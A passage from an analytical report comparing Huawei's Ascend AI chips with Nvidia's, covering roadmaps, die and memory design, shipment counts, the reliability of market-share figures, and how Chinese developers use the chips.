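| 2025 | 910C | No 4-bit mode | 3.2 | B300 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Early 2026 | 950PR | 2 | 1.6 | B300 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Late 2026 | 950DT | 2 | 4 | Rubin | About 35 | 22 |
| 2027 | 960DT | 4 | 9.6 | Rubin | About 35 | 22 |
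| 2028 | 970 | 8 | 14.4 | Rubin Ultra | About 38 | About 31 |

A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes. Epoch AI estimated the figures for Rubin Ultra, and its comparisons also imply the 4-bit figure for Rubin. The 960DT's memory speed comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which gives the chip's memory capacity as 288 GB, twice that of the largest 950DT.

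Huawei plans to double the 4-bit speed of its chips with each generation, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead in 4-bit speed to grow from 6.75 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027. After that estimate, in September 2026, Huawei moved the 960DT's release from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year. If the chip ships in volume on the new date, Nvidia's lead will be about nine times (35 ÷ 4) for most of 2027.

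Epoch AI also estimated that the 970 would be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, four years after the B200 appeared. The gap could be shorter. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that the 960PR's 4-bit speed would be double what observers had expected. If observers had expected the 4,000 trillion operations per second listed on the 2025 roadmap, the 960PR would reach the 970's 4-bit target more than a year early. However, the 960PR would be a chip for prefill, and 4-bit speed is a weak indicator of training performance.

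### What the designs disclose

Some specifications are evidence of Huawei's supply problems. Huawei cut the area of compute silicon in its best chip by 40%, from two dies of about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to two of about 400 in the 950. According to Epoch AI, it did this because large dies are more likely to contain a defect and it expected to depend much more on SMIC for the 950 than it had for the 910C. Nvidia, which can use TSMC's more mature processes, puts two dies of nearly the maximum printable size in each Blackwell chip.

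The smaller dies made the 950 slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei rates a system of 384 910Cs at 300,000 trillion operations per second, or about 780 trillion per chip. The best version of the 950DT performs 547 trillion, according to figures from Huawei's white paper that Lockwood collected in *ascend 910*. On total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, the 910C scores about 12,500 and the 950DT about 8,750. The 950's headline figures are higher only because it also supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not.

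Xu's forecasts fit this pattern. He expected the full Atlas 950 to train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system with 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 20% less training work than a 910C. When running trained models, where the shorter numbers help more, each would do about 24% more work.

Huawei also sells 950s with some cores switched off. This is common in the industry because it lets makers sell dies with small defects. The white paper lists versions of the 950DT with 36, 32 and 28 cores, and only the 36-core version reaches the speed Huawei announced. The first 950PR product, the Atlas 350 card, uses the 28-core version. It performs 804 trillion 8-bit operations per second instead of 1,000 trillion, and its memory is smaller and slower than that of the best 950PR.

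The Atlas 950 uses better chips, but not ones with all 36 cores working. Huawei's product page gives the 8-bit speed of a 64-chip cabinet as 58,800 trillion operations per second. That is 919 trillion per chip, which matches the white paper's figure for a 950PR with 32 cores. Dies with all 36 cores working may be scarce, though Huawei could also be saving them for other products.

The 950PR's memory is probably the clearest sign of a shortage. Xu called it a "low-cost HBM", but it is only half as fast as the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks it more closely resembles LPDDR, the memory used in phones, and is not HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies for HBM. The photograph is weak evidence, but Epoch AI's view also fits what the Chinese memory maker CXMT was producing in early 2026, which was a lot of LPDDR and very little HBM.

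Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slow memory, for prefill. This was sensible because during prefill, unlike decode, a chip can process many words each time it reads the model's parameters, so it spends relatively little time waiting for data. Huawei could then save its HBM for the 950DT, which it scheduled for three quarters later, when CXMT would be making more. Huawei announced the 950DT with 144 GB of memory, but the product page for the Atlas 950 lists chips with 96 GB, which suggests that HBM was still short.

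### LogicFolding

LogicFolding is Huawei's plan to stack compute dies. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at densities equivalent to 5 nanometres or worse until at least the end of the decade. Even if SMIC cannot print smaller transistors, Huawei can fit more of them into the same area by adding a second layer.

Huawei divides a circuit between two dies and joins them face to face. The technique, hybrid bonding, connects copper pads on the two dies directly, without the solder bumps used in HBM, so the connections can be much denser. Some signals then take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

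Huawei also hopes to stack memory directly on the compute dies. Data currently enters and leaves a compute die along its edges. Doubling the sides of a square die quadruples its area, and roughly its computing power, but only doubles the length of its edges. Stacking would allow connections across the whole face of the die, so their number would grow as fast as its computing power.

The first product is a phone processor, the 2026 Kirin. Huawei reports that stacking raised its density by 54%, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, cut power use by 41% and increased peak clock speed by 13%. Two complete layers would have doubled the density, so Huawei has apparently stacked only part of the chip. It aims for a density of 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, which it equates with a 1.4-nanometre process.

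A phone processor is much easier to stack than an AI chip. It draws perhaps 10 watts, compared with hundreds for an Ascend, and its small dies are less likely to contain defects. The Kirin results are therefore weak evidence that Huawei can power and cool two stacked AI dies, let alone produce them in volume. The Ascend 990 will be the first Ascend to use the technique, in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack dies too, using a 1.6-nanometre process with much denser transistors.

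### Which dates Huawei met

| Promised in September 2025 | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source release of most of CANN, its chip software | End of 2025 | Huawei said in early 2026 that it had released all of it |
| 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | Card on sale from 20 March, with 28 cores |
| 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | In use by mid-November |
| Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Product page lists up to 1,024 chips |
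| 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 960DT moved to the first quarter, 960PR to the third |
| Atlas 960 with up to 15,488 chips | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Latest announced system has up to 4,096 chips |
| 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | Still planned for 2028 |

Huawei has a good record so far of meeting its announced dates. Lockwood gives the date the 950PR card went on sale. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that a 950DT cluster for foreign customers, costing 1 billion yuan, began work in mid-November. Huawei Cloud had planned to open its 950 service in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The claim about CANN is based on Huawei's own press release for a trade fair in Barcelona.

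Huawei's record on size is worse. Jin (2026), in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*, also described the system shown in July as having 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number promised. At 96 GB per chip, it has about 98 TB of on-chip memory, compared with the 1,152 TB Xu announced. Huawei designed the network to join eight such groups, and it had until the end of December to deliver the larger system on time.

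Huawei has brought the 960 chip forward but made the largest system smaller. Another rotating chairman, David Wang, gave the chip's new dates, as quoted in AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The system Huawei announced with them has 4,096 chips and can perform up to 8 million trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Huawei had promised the same speed from the Atlas 950 in 2026.

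Other companies' announcements need the same check. In 2025, Nvidia planned a 2027 release for the NVL576, a system that links several racks of Rubin Ultra chips. Epoch AI cites recent reports that the date has slipped to 2028, so Nvidia also misses targets for its largest systems. Nobody can yet check Enflame's 2027 target for its fourth-generation products, which are still at the sample stage with prospective new customers.

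### Why peak figures mislead

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it would perform if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. In practice they often wait for data. Peak figures also depend on the length of the numbers, so Nvidia's lead over Huawei varies a great deal with the measure:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | B300 relative to 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion | 6.75 times |
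| 16-bit operations per second | 547 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 4.1 times |
| Memory speed | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 | 2 times |
| 4-bit operations per second, per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 3.4 times |
| Memory speed per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | Level |

The B300's 16-bit figure comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model trained on a version of that chip. The prices and most of the other comparisons come from Epoch AI.

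The 4-bit comparison matters to a company that runs models in 4-bit form for many users at once. For a company training a model with 16-bit numbers, the B300 is about four times as fast. Memory speed matters most when a chip generates text for a few users, and the B300's memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's. The 950DT's memory is slightly faster than the H100's.

The equal result per dollar is uncertain because Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumed $20,000, which looked reasonable because Lockwood gives a price of $8.2 million for the 384-chip system, or about $21,000 per 910C including its share of the network. But The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said that Huawei had recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (罗夏, 2026) reported a smaller rise of 20% to 50% in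 two months and attributed it mainly to the cost of HBM.

If $20,000 was the price before a 60% increase, the 950DT now costs $32,000 and offers 0.125 GB/s per dollar. The B300 would then be 60% better value even on the measure most favourable to Huawei. But Chinese companies cannot buy the B300 directly, so the comparison matters more for buyers in other countries.

### Scale-up systems

Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange partial results. A scale-up system joins a group of chips with a network so fast that they work almost as one machine. Data leaving the group has to use a slower network. In Nvidia's case, the transfer speed per chip falls from 900 GB/s to 100 GB/s.

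Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, the cloud version of its Atlas 900 A3 system, joins 384 910Cs across 16 racks. It has nearly twice the peak 16-bit speed of 72 B300s, but needs more than five times as many chips. Huawei says customers had installed more than 1,000 systems of this type by September 2026, up from more than 300 a year earlier. These installations are better evidence of a working product than a roadmap is, though Huawei counts the systems itself.

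Huawei's figures for its larger networks are hard to compare with Nvidia's. Huawei advertises a link speed of 2 TB/s for each 950DT, which probably counts traffic in both directions. If so, the speed in each direction is about 1 TB/s, close to the 0.9 TB/s of a Blackwell chip. The network in Nvidia's rack, however, is non-blocking, which means that every chip can send at full speed at the same time, whichever chips it is sending to. The network in CloudMatrix 384 is also non-blocking.

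Huawei's design for an 8,192-chip network connects 64 chips within a rack, 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips, and eight of these groups into the full system. Each chip can send data into the network at 1 TB/s, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, where congestion may slow it. Two neighbouring chips can therefore exchange data much faster than two at opposite ends of the system.

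Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the system's bisection bandwidth (the speed at which one half of the system can send data to the other half) or the speed between pairs of chips at different distances. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of the system's peak speed a large model could use. Huawei has also given few details about the production of its in-house memory.

Xu's comparison of the Atlas 950 with Nvidia's Rubin rack depends heavily on the measure used. He said the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times as much computing power. The chip figure counts each of the two dies in a Rubin package separately, as Nvidia did when it called the rack NVL144. Nvidia now counts packages. By that count, the Atlas 950 would have 114 times as many chips, and each Rubin chip would be about 17 times as powerful as a 950DT. With the 1,024 chips listed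 on the product page, the Atlas 950 has only about 80% of the Rubin rack's computing power.

Large systems help with mixture-of-experts models, which include most of DeepSeek's. These models consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer parameters to store and read. The messages between chips are small, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links. However, larger systems are more complicated, use more power and have more parts that can fail. Huawei says its 960 system will use 5,500 optical units of a new type in place of 40,000 conventional modules, saving more than 550 kilowatts.

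### Measured speed and utilisation

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), by Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow, reports the most detailed published test of a Huawei system. Their engineers ran the DeepSeek-R1 model on 910C chips, assigning prefill and decode to separate groups of chips and spreading the model's experts over 320 dies. Each chip processed 6,688 input tokens (fragments of text) per second during prefill and generated 1,943 per second during decode, while every user received a new token at least once every 50 milliseconds.

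When the engineers tightened that limit to 15 milliseconds, decode fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. Serving each user about three times as fast cut the chip's total output by 72%. Xu's forecast that an Atlas 950 would generate 19.6 million tokens per second, or about 2,400 per chip, is hard to interpret because he named neither a model nor a time limit.

DeepSeek reported that its Nvidia H800s generated an average of about 1,850 tokens per second each in early 2025, slightly fewer than Huawei's 910Cs. But DeepSeek measured a public service over a whole day, as demand rose and fell, while Huawei ran a controlled test. Huawei's result shows that a well-tuned 910C system can serve a large model efficiently, but not that the 910C is as good as an H800.

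A customer's test was less favourable. Lockwood cites a report that DeepSeek's research put the 910C at 60% of the H100's performance when running trained models. The 910C's peak 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's and its memory is almost as fast, so it performed worse than its specifications suggest. Huawei later got a better result, possibly because its engineers had tuned the software for one model and used the large network. Huawei Cloud has since described a service built on the same type of system in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

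For training, the usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs. Developers commonly estimate the work as six operations for each active parameter and each token. Suppose a model uses 20 billion parameters per token and a 950DT processes 1,000 tokens per second:

6 × 20 billion × 1,000 = 120 trillion operations per second.

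Divided by the chip's 16-bit peak of 547 trillion, that is an MFU of 22%.

Huawei reported an MFU of 30% in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), for training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Its engineers simulated different designs to find one that suited the hardware, and favoured wider layers because Ascend chips have fast arithmetic relative to their memory and network speed. A developer with a different design might get a lower figure. In *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei reported that software improvements had raised a smaller model's MFU by 35% in relative terms, which would take an MFU of 20% to 27%.

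Nvidia chips do not always achieve a higher MFU. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for the main phase of training on B300s, or 18% including the time lost warming up after restarts. Even so, each B300 performed about 470 trillion useful operations per second, and a 950DT would need an MFU of 86% to match it. A slower chip can reach a high MFU more easily because its memory and network do not have to supply data as fast to keep it busy. The figures also come from different models, so comparing them does not show which company's software is better.

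*ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on using AI to write training software, compares Ascend chips and H100s more fairly by counting the operations in each part of the model the same way on both, instead of relying on the totals that the training programs report. This matters because attention, the calculation that relates words to one another, made up 26.5% of the work in one Ascend test and 18.8% in an H100 test. But the Ascend models had only 130 million and 1 billion parameters, so the tests provide little evidence about training on thousands of chips.

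There is even less published evidence for the 950's large systems. Epoch AI found too few results from real workloads to conclude that Huawei's networks make up for its weaker chips.

### CUDA and CANN

Software explains part of the difference between peak and measured speed. Programs for Nvidia chips use Nvidia's CUDA platform, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN, first released in 2018. Both translate a model's calculations into instructions for the chip and manage its memory and communication. Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

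Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. Its main example is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Even with help from Huawei engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. This is stronger evidence about sustained use than Huawei's Pangu results, because DeepSeek was an outside customer training its own model. But DeepSeek used earlier Ascend chips, and both the hardware and the software have changed since.

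Huawei has changed the hardware to make programming easier. Earlier Ascend chips applied one instruction to a whole block of numbers, which is efficient but awkward for irregular calculations. The 950 can also run many small threads, as CUDA programs do. Huawei used some die area for this even while making its dies smaller, which suggests it considered programming difficulty a serious obstacle to sales.

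Outside developers are also contributing to CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips. DeepSeek has released Ascend versions of some of its software, including DeepGEMM, a library for multiplying matrices. 罗夏 reported that developers can now use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips, so they have less code to rewrite when they switch. Epoch AI thinks such work could help CANN catch up, because Chinese developers short of computing power have a strong incentive to find and fix its weaknesses. It says that for now they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

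## Shipment counts, market share and use by AI developers

Shipment counts are the closest thing to a record of which AI chips Chinese companies buy. The most widely quoted come from IDC, an American market research company. Reuters saw IDC's figures for 2025 and reported them in an article that Khaleej Times also ran, as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). IDC put shipments in China at about 4 million accelerator cards. Nvidia supplied 55% of them, AMD 4%, and Chinese makers 41%, or about 1.65 million cards.

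IDC has since counted shipments for the first half of 2026. The shares below come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), T-Head's number comes from the Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), and the total comes from Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

| Maker | Cards in 2025 | Share | Cards in first half of 2026 | Share |
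|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | About 80,000 | 2% | About 60,000 | 3% |
| All makers | 4,000,000 | | 2,007,000 | |

Nvidia shipped 44% fewer cards than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000. Huawei's growth looks weaker when compared with the previous six months. Its 2025 total implies that it shipped roughly 410,000 to 510,000 cards in the second half of that year, so its shipments grew by 12% to 39% from that half to the next. T-Head's 133,000 cards were almost exactly half its 2025 total. Demand was growing much faster, so Huawei and T-Head were probably short of chips to sell.

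The smaller designers grew faster as a group. IDC separates GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia makes, from chips with other designs, such as Ascend. Total GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000. Subtracting Nvidia's cards leaves about 310,000 from AMD and Chinese GPU designers such as Moore Threads, up from about 130,000 a year earlier.

### How reliable the counts are

Market research companies usually estimate shipments by asking chip makers, server makers and large buyers what they sold or bought, then checking the answers against company accounts and supply-chain data. No auditor checks the resulting counts, which also include cards that have been delivered but are still in a warehouse.

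The Nvidia figure is the hardest to interpret. IDC did not say which products it covers, or whether it includes the B200 and B300, which Nvidia cannot lawfully sell to China (凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026)). Lawful sales of the H200, an improved H100 with more memory, explain little of it. Nvidia executives said these sales made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, according to the Southern Metropolis Daily. Nvidia's total revenue for February to July 2026 was about $173 billion, including its forecast for the last three months, so 1% of data-centre revenue would be at most $1.7 billion. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 70,000 H200s. The other 600,000 cards could include both cheap cards for running small models and smuggled Blackwell chips such as the B200.

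Eric Xu of Huawei said in September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was hard to count, but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in the data Huawei could collect. IDC's figures for the first half of the year do not support this, though Xu may have had later or different data.

Company accounts cast doubt on at least one of IDC's smaller figures. IDC estimated that MetaX shipped about 66,000 cards in 2025, or 4% of the Chinese total. But MetaX reported in its listing announcement that it had sold slightly more than 25,000 chips in total up to June 2025. Even if it sold all of those in 2025, it would have had to sell another 41,000 in the second half to match IDC's estimate. At its earlier average price of 68,000 yuan per chip, those would have brought in 2.8 billion yuan, twice its revenue for the first half of 2026. IDC may have overestimated MetaX's sales or counted cheaper products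 that the company left out.

IDC's figure of 812,000 for Huawei is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 units produced in 2025. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both may rely on the same industry sources and Huawei publishes no figure to compare them with.

The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), while IDC puts their shares at 55% and 20%. Bernstein may have counted money or computing power instead of cards. It forecast that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% in 2026. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19% this year, to about 4.8 million cards, and 8% of that would be about 380,000. By IDC's count, Nvidia had already shipped far more than that by June.

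### Cards, packages and dies

IDC counts cards, most of which carry one package. Huawei shipped 812,000 cards, 37% as many as Nvidia. If all of them carried a 910C, which has two compute dies, Huawei shipped about 1.6 million dies. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for China, has one die, so Huawei could have shipped 74% as many dies as Nvidia.

Confusion between dies and packaged chips might also explain why Huawei's revenue looks low for the number of cards it is thought to have shipped. Press estimates put its 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion, or about $9,200 for each of IDC's 812,000 cards, but the price of its 384-chip system works out at about $21,000 per 910C. Huawei may have sold many cheaper cards, such as the single-die 910B. Alternatively, the 812,000 may be dies, enough for 406,000 two-die 910Cs at about $18,500 each, which is much closer to $21,000. The revenue estimate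 is too rough to show which explanation is right, but if the 812,000 are dies, most estimates of Huawei's contribution to Chinese computing power would fall by half.

The measure of performance matters even more. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the US threshold for arithmetic but gave it fast memory:

| | 16-bit operations per second | Relative to H100 | Memory speed | Relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
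| H100 | 989 trillion | 1 | 3.35 TB/s | 1 |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 0.15 | 4.0 TB/s | 1.19 |
| Ascend 910C | About 780 trillion | 0.79 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.96 |

If every Nvidia card in IDC's 2025 count was an H20 and every Huawei card was a 910C, Nvidia's 2.2 million cards could together do as much arithmetic per second as 330,000 H100s (2.2 million × 0.15), and Huawei's 812,000 cards could do as much as 640,000 H100s. Nvidia shipped 73% of the two companies' cards, but under this assumption it supplied only 34% of their combined arithmetic capacity. Its share of their combined memory bandwidth would have been 77%.

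The true mix is unknown, so the second and third rows below vary the assumptions. The second row replaces a tenth of the Nvidia cards with B300s. The third replaces half of the Huawei cards with 910Bs, each assumed to be half as fast as a 910C in both respects.

| Assumed mix in 2025 | Nvidia's share of cards | Share of 16-bit arithmetic | Share of memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H20s; all 910Cs | 73% | 34% | 77% |
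| 90% H20s, 10% B300s; all 910Cs | 73% | 55% | 79% |
| All H20s; half 910Cs, half 910Bs | 73% | 41% | 82% |

Who leads in arithmetic depends on which models made up a tenth of the Nvidia cards, and IDC's published totals don't identify them. Nvidia leads in memory speed in every row of the table. A company that mainly generates text for users would therefore have had good reason to prefer the H20, even though its total processing performance (TPP) is less than a fifth of the 910C's.

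Card shipments can also rise with little or no growth in total computing power. In 2026 Huawei began shipping the 950PR, which has about half the TPP of an H100, alongside the 910C. If half of the 572,000 cards were 950PRs and the rest were 910Cs, they equal about 370,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Huawei's shipments in the second half of 2025 equal between 325,000 and 405,000 H100e if they were all 910Cs. On those assumptions, the total computing power Huawei shipped may not have grown.

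### Why market share is weak evidence of quality

The fall in Nvidia's shipments would have raised Huawei's market share even if Huawei had not improved its chips or sold more of them. IDC's growth rates imply that buyers in China received about 1.9 million cards in the first half of 2025. Nvidia's shipments then fell by about 530,000. If every other maker, including Huawei, had shipped the same number as before, Huawei's share would have risen from about 16% to 22%.

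US export controls account for part of Nvidia's decline. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told AP that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. Huang has a commercial interest in blaming the controls, but few in the industry dispute that Nvidia dominated the market. Chinese companies have never been able to choose legally between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's 950DT for use in China.

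Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. By the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, the Chinese government had switched to promoting domestic chips. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that companies now need Beijing's approval to import even lawful Nvidia chips.

State-funded buyers have even less choice. Many of the computing centres that local governments built in 2025 came with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", according to Khaleej Times. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In September 2026 the industry ministry published a five-year plan that calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 cards and more work on adapting them to Chinese chips. A sale to one of these centres is evidence that the chip met a minimum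 standard and that its maker could deliver, but not that the buyer preferred it.

Private companies have more freedom but face a severe shortage of computing power. The Securities Times cited figures from a government research institute showing that demand for AI computing in China rose by 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while effective supply rose by 128%. If supply had matched demand a year earlier, demand would now be about 2.3 times supply. Biren's managers told investors in May that cloud companies were willing to test new Chinese chips because they couldn't meet demand with the chips they had. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects the shortage to be worst in 2027 and 2028 (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年，平头哥会成为阿里云芯片主力*). When supply is this short, almost any working chip will sell, so a company's sales depend mostly on how many it can get made.

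### What developers use Chinese chips for

How AI developers use the chips is a better test of quality. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, is the hardest job because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt all of them. Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with much less data and usually far fewer chips. Inference means running the finished model. A service can divide this work among many small groups of chips, so a fault affects only some users.

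News reports often say that a model "uses" or "runs on" Chinese chips without separating these stages. The main public cases are:

| Model | Chips | Reported use | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Ascend | Training, without completing a run | Press report |
| Huawei Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend | Pre-training | Huawei, both developer and chip maker |
| Zhipu GLM-Image | Ascend | The whole training process | Developer |
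| Zhipu GLM-5 | Ascend, Cambricon and others | Inference | Developer |
| DeepSeek V4 | Ascend | Inference | Developer |
| Alibaba's next Qwen model | T-Head | Training, stage unspecified | Alibaba, both developer and owner of the chip maker |

The account of DeepSeek's failed R2 run comes from an August 2025 Financial Times report, which cited unnamed people familiar with the project and said that DeepSeek kept Ascend for inference. Unnamed sources are weaker evidence than a technical paper, but companies rarely publish papers about failed training runs, so press reports are often the only way to learn of them.

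DeepSeek said that V4, released in April 2026, was adapted for Ascend. This claim is about running the model, not training it, and outsiders can check it because DeepSeek published the model's weights. The developers of vLLM Ascend, an open-source program for running models on Huawei chips, list several Ascend systems that support V4-Pro (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Analysts cited by AP said that training models like DeepSeek's still relied on Nvidia.

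DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times. That would be half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. A plan of that size from a company that has used both Huawei and Nvidia chips is good evidence that the 950DT suits inference, though DeepSeek cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in China.

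Among companies that don't make chips, Zhipu has made the clearest claim of training a model on Chinese ones. Zhipu is a Beijing developer that the US put on its Entity List in January 2025. In January 2026 it announced the image generator GLM-Image and said it had trained the model entirely on Ascend servers. But GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's V3, so it is weak evidence that Ascend can handle the largest training runs. When Zhipu released GLM-5, a much larger language model, in February, it named Chinese chips that customers could use to run it.

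The Chinese trade publication Economic Observer likewise reported in late November 2026 that Chinese chips are used mostly for inference and fine-tuning. For large training runs, Chinese internet companies and model developers had installed or planned clusters abroad totalling nearly 100,000 cards, mainly Nvidia B200s. Those cards would match the 16-bit computing power of about 410,000 of the best 950DTs. Counts of shipments into China exclude them, so Nvidia's share of the computing power available to Chinese developers is higher than IDC's figures suggest, and its share of the power they use for training is probably higher still. Li (2026) drew a similar contrast in July in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

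Some companies have paused or changed these overseas projects since the US rule of November 2026, so the division may not last. Nvidia has also halted shipments of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. A Chinese analyst quoted by Tao expected that a long halt would speed up the move to domestic chips for inference, which is what many companies had wanted the H200 for.

### Alibaba's next Qwen model

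On 19 November 2026, the day the rule took effect, Alibaba told investors that it had begun training its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, its own chip company. 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：未来绝大部分模型会完全依赖于国产芯片做训练* (2026) quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as saying that training had started on this year's generation of T-Head chips. Wu did not say how many chips there were or whether they were being used for all of the pre-training, part of it or only later stages. If Alibaba completes the main pre-training run on these chips, it will be the strongest evidence so far that a Chinese chip can train a leading language model.

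Wu also said that the next T-Head chip, due in the first quarter of 2027, would fully support training very large models. This suggests that the current chip, the Zhenwu M890, has difficulty at that scale. The statement that nearly all models would eventually depend on Chinese chips for both pre-training and post-training (fine-tuning and similar later stages) was a prediction.

It is also unclear whether the "next-generation" model Wu meant was Qwen 4 or one of its successors. Alibaba (2026) had announced in September that Qwen 4 was already in training and that the successors, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, would have 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

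News outlets were less careful than Wu. The headline of *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, could suggest that training was finished, although the article said it was still in progress. The article also put mass production of two future T-Head chips, the V900 and J900, in 2027, but Yicai's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026) dated the J900 to 2028.

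Alibaba is unlikely to have invented the training run, because its shares trade in New York and a false statement on an earnings call could expose it to lawsuits. But Wu's statement would be true even if T-Head chips did only a small part of the work. A technical report giving the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation, like the one Huawei published for Pangu, would be much better evidence.

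Alibaba's plans for allocating its chips support the claim. Wu said that its flagship chips would go first to training large models, its own before those of close partners, and that it would use other Chinese chips for some of its internal inference, according to 陈. In a shortage, using chips for training leaves Alibaba fewer to rent to cloud customers, so it presumably thinks the flagship chips are good enough for training. However, it may have had little choice, since it also expects T-Head to be its cloud business's main chip supplier from 2027.

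### Huawei's sales abroad

Foreign buyers could provide a fairer test of Huawei's chips, because many can also buy from Nvidia. The Straits Times reported that Huawei is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad and has looked for customers in Malaysia and Egypt. The known numbers are very small so far. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips by the end of 2026, but the minister's office withdrew the statement a day later.

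Huawei's new 950DT cluster for foreign customers, which cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), is probably larger. If chips at $20,000 to $32,000 each made up the full cost, the cluster would contain 4,700 to 7,500 of them, equal to about 1% of the number of cards Huawei shipped in China in the first half of the year.

Huawei's shortage of chips at home limits exports, since every Ascend it sends abroad is one fewer for Chinese customers who are already waiting. It may export some anyway to win early customers or to support Beijing's foreign policy, so a few thousand exported chips do not imply a surplus. In Malaysia, the new US licence requirement gives buyers a reason to consider Ascend whether or not they think it is the better chip.

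## Estimating production from wafers, yields and memory

Shipment counts only cover chips that have already reached a buyer. To estimate how many chips Huawei can make, this year or in 2028, analysts start with the silicon wafers and memory that go into each one. Many of the inputs are uncertain, but analysts can use this calculation, unlike a count of finished cards, to work out which part is in shortest supply.

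### The calculation

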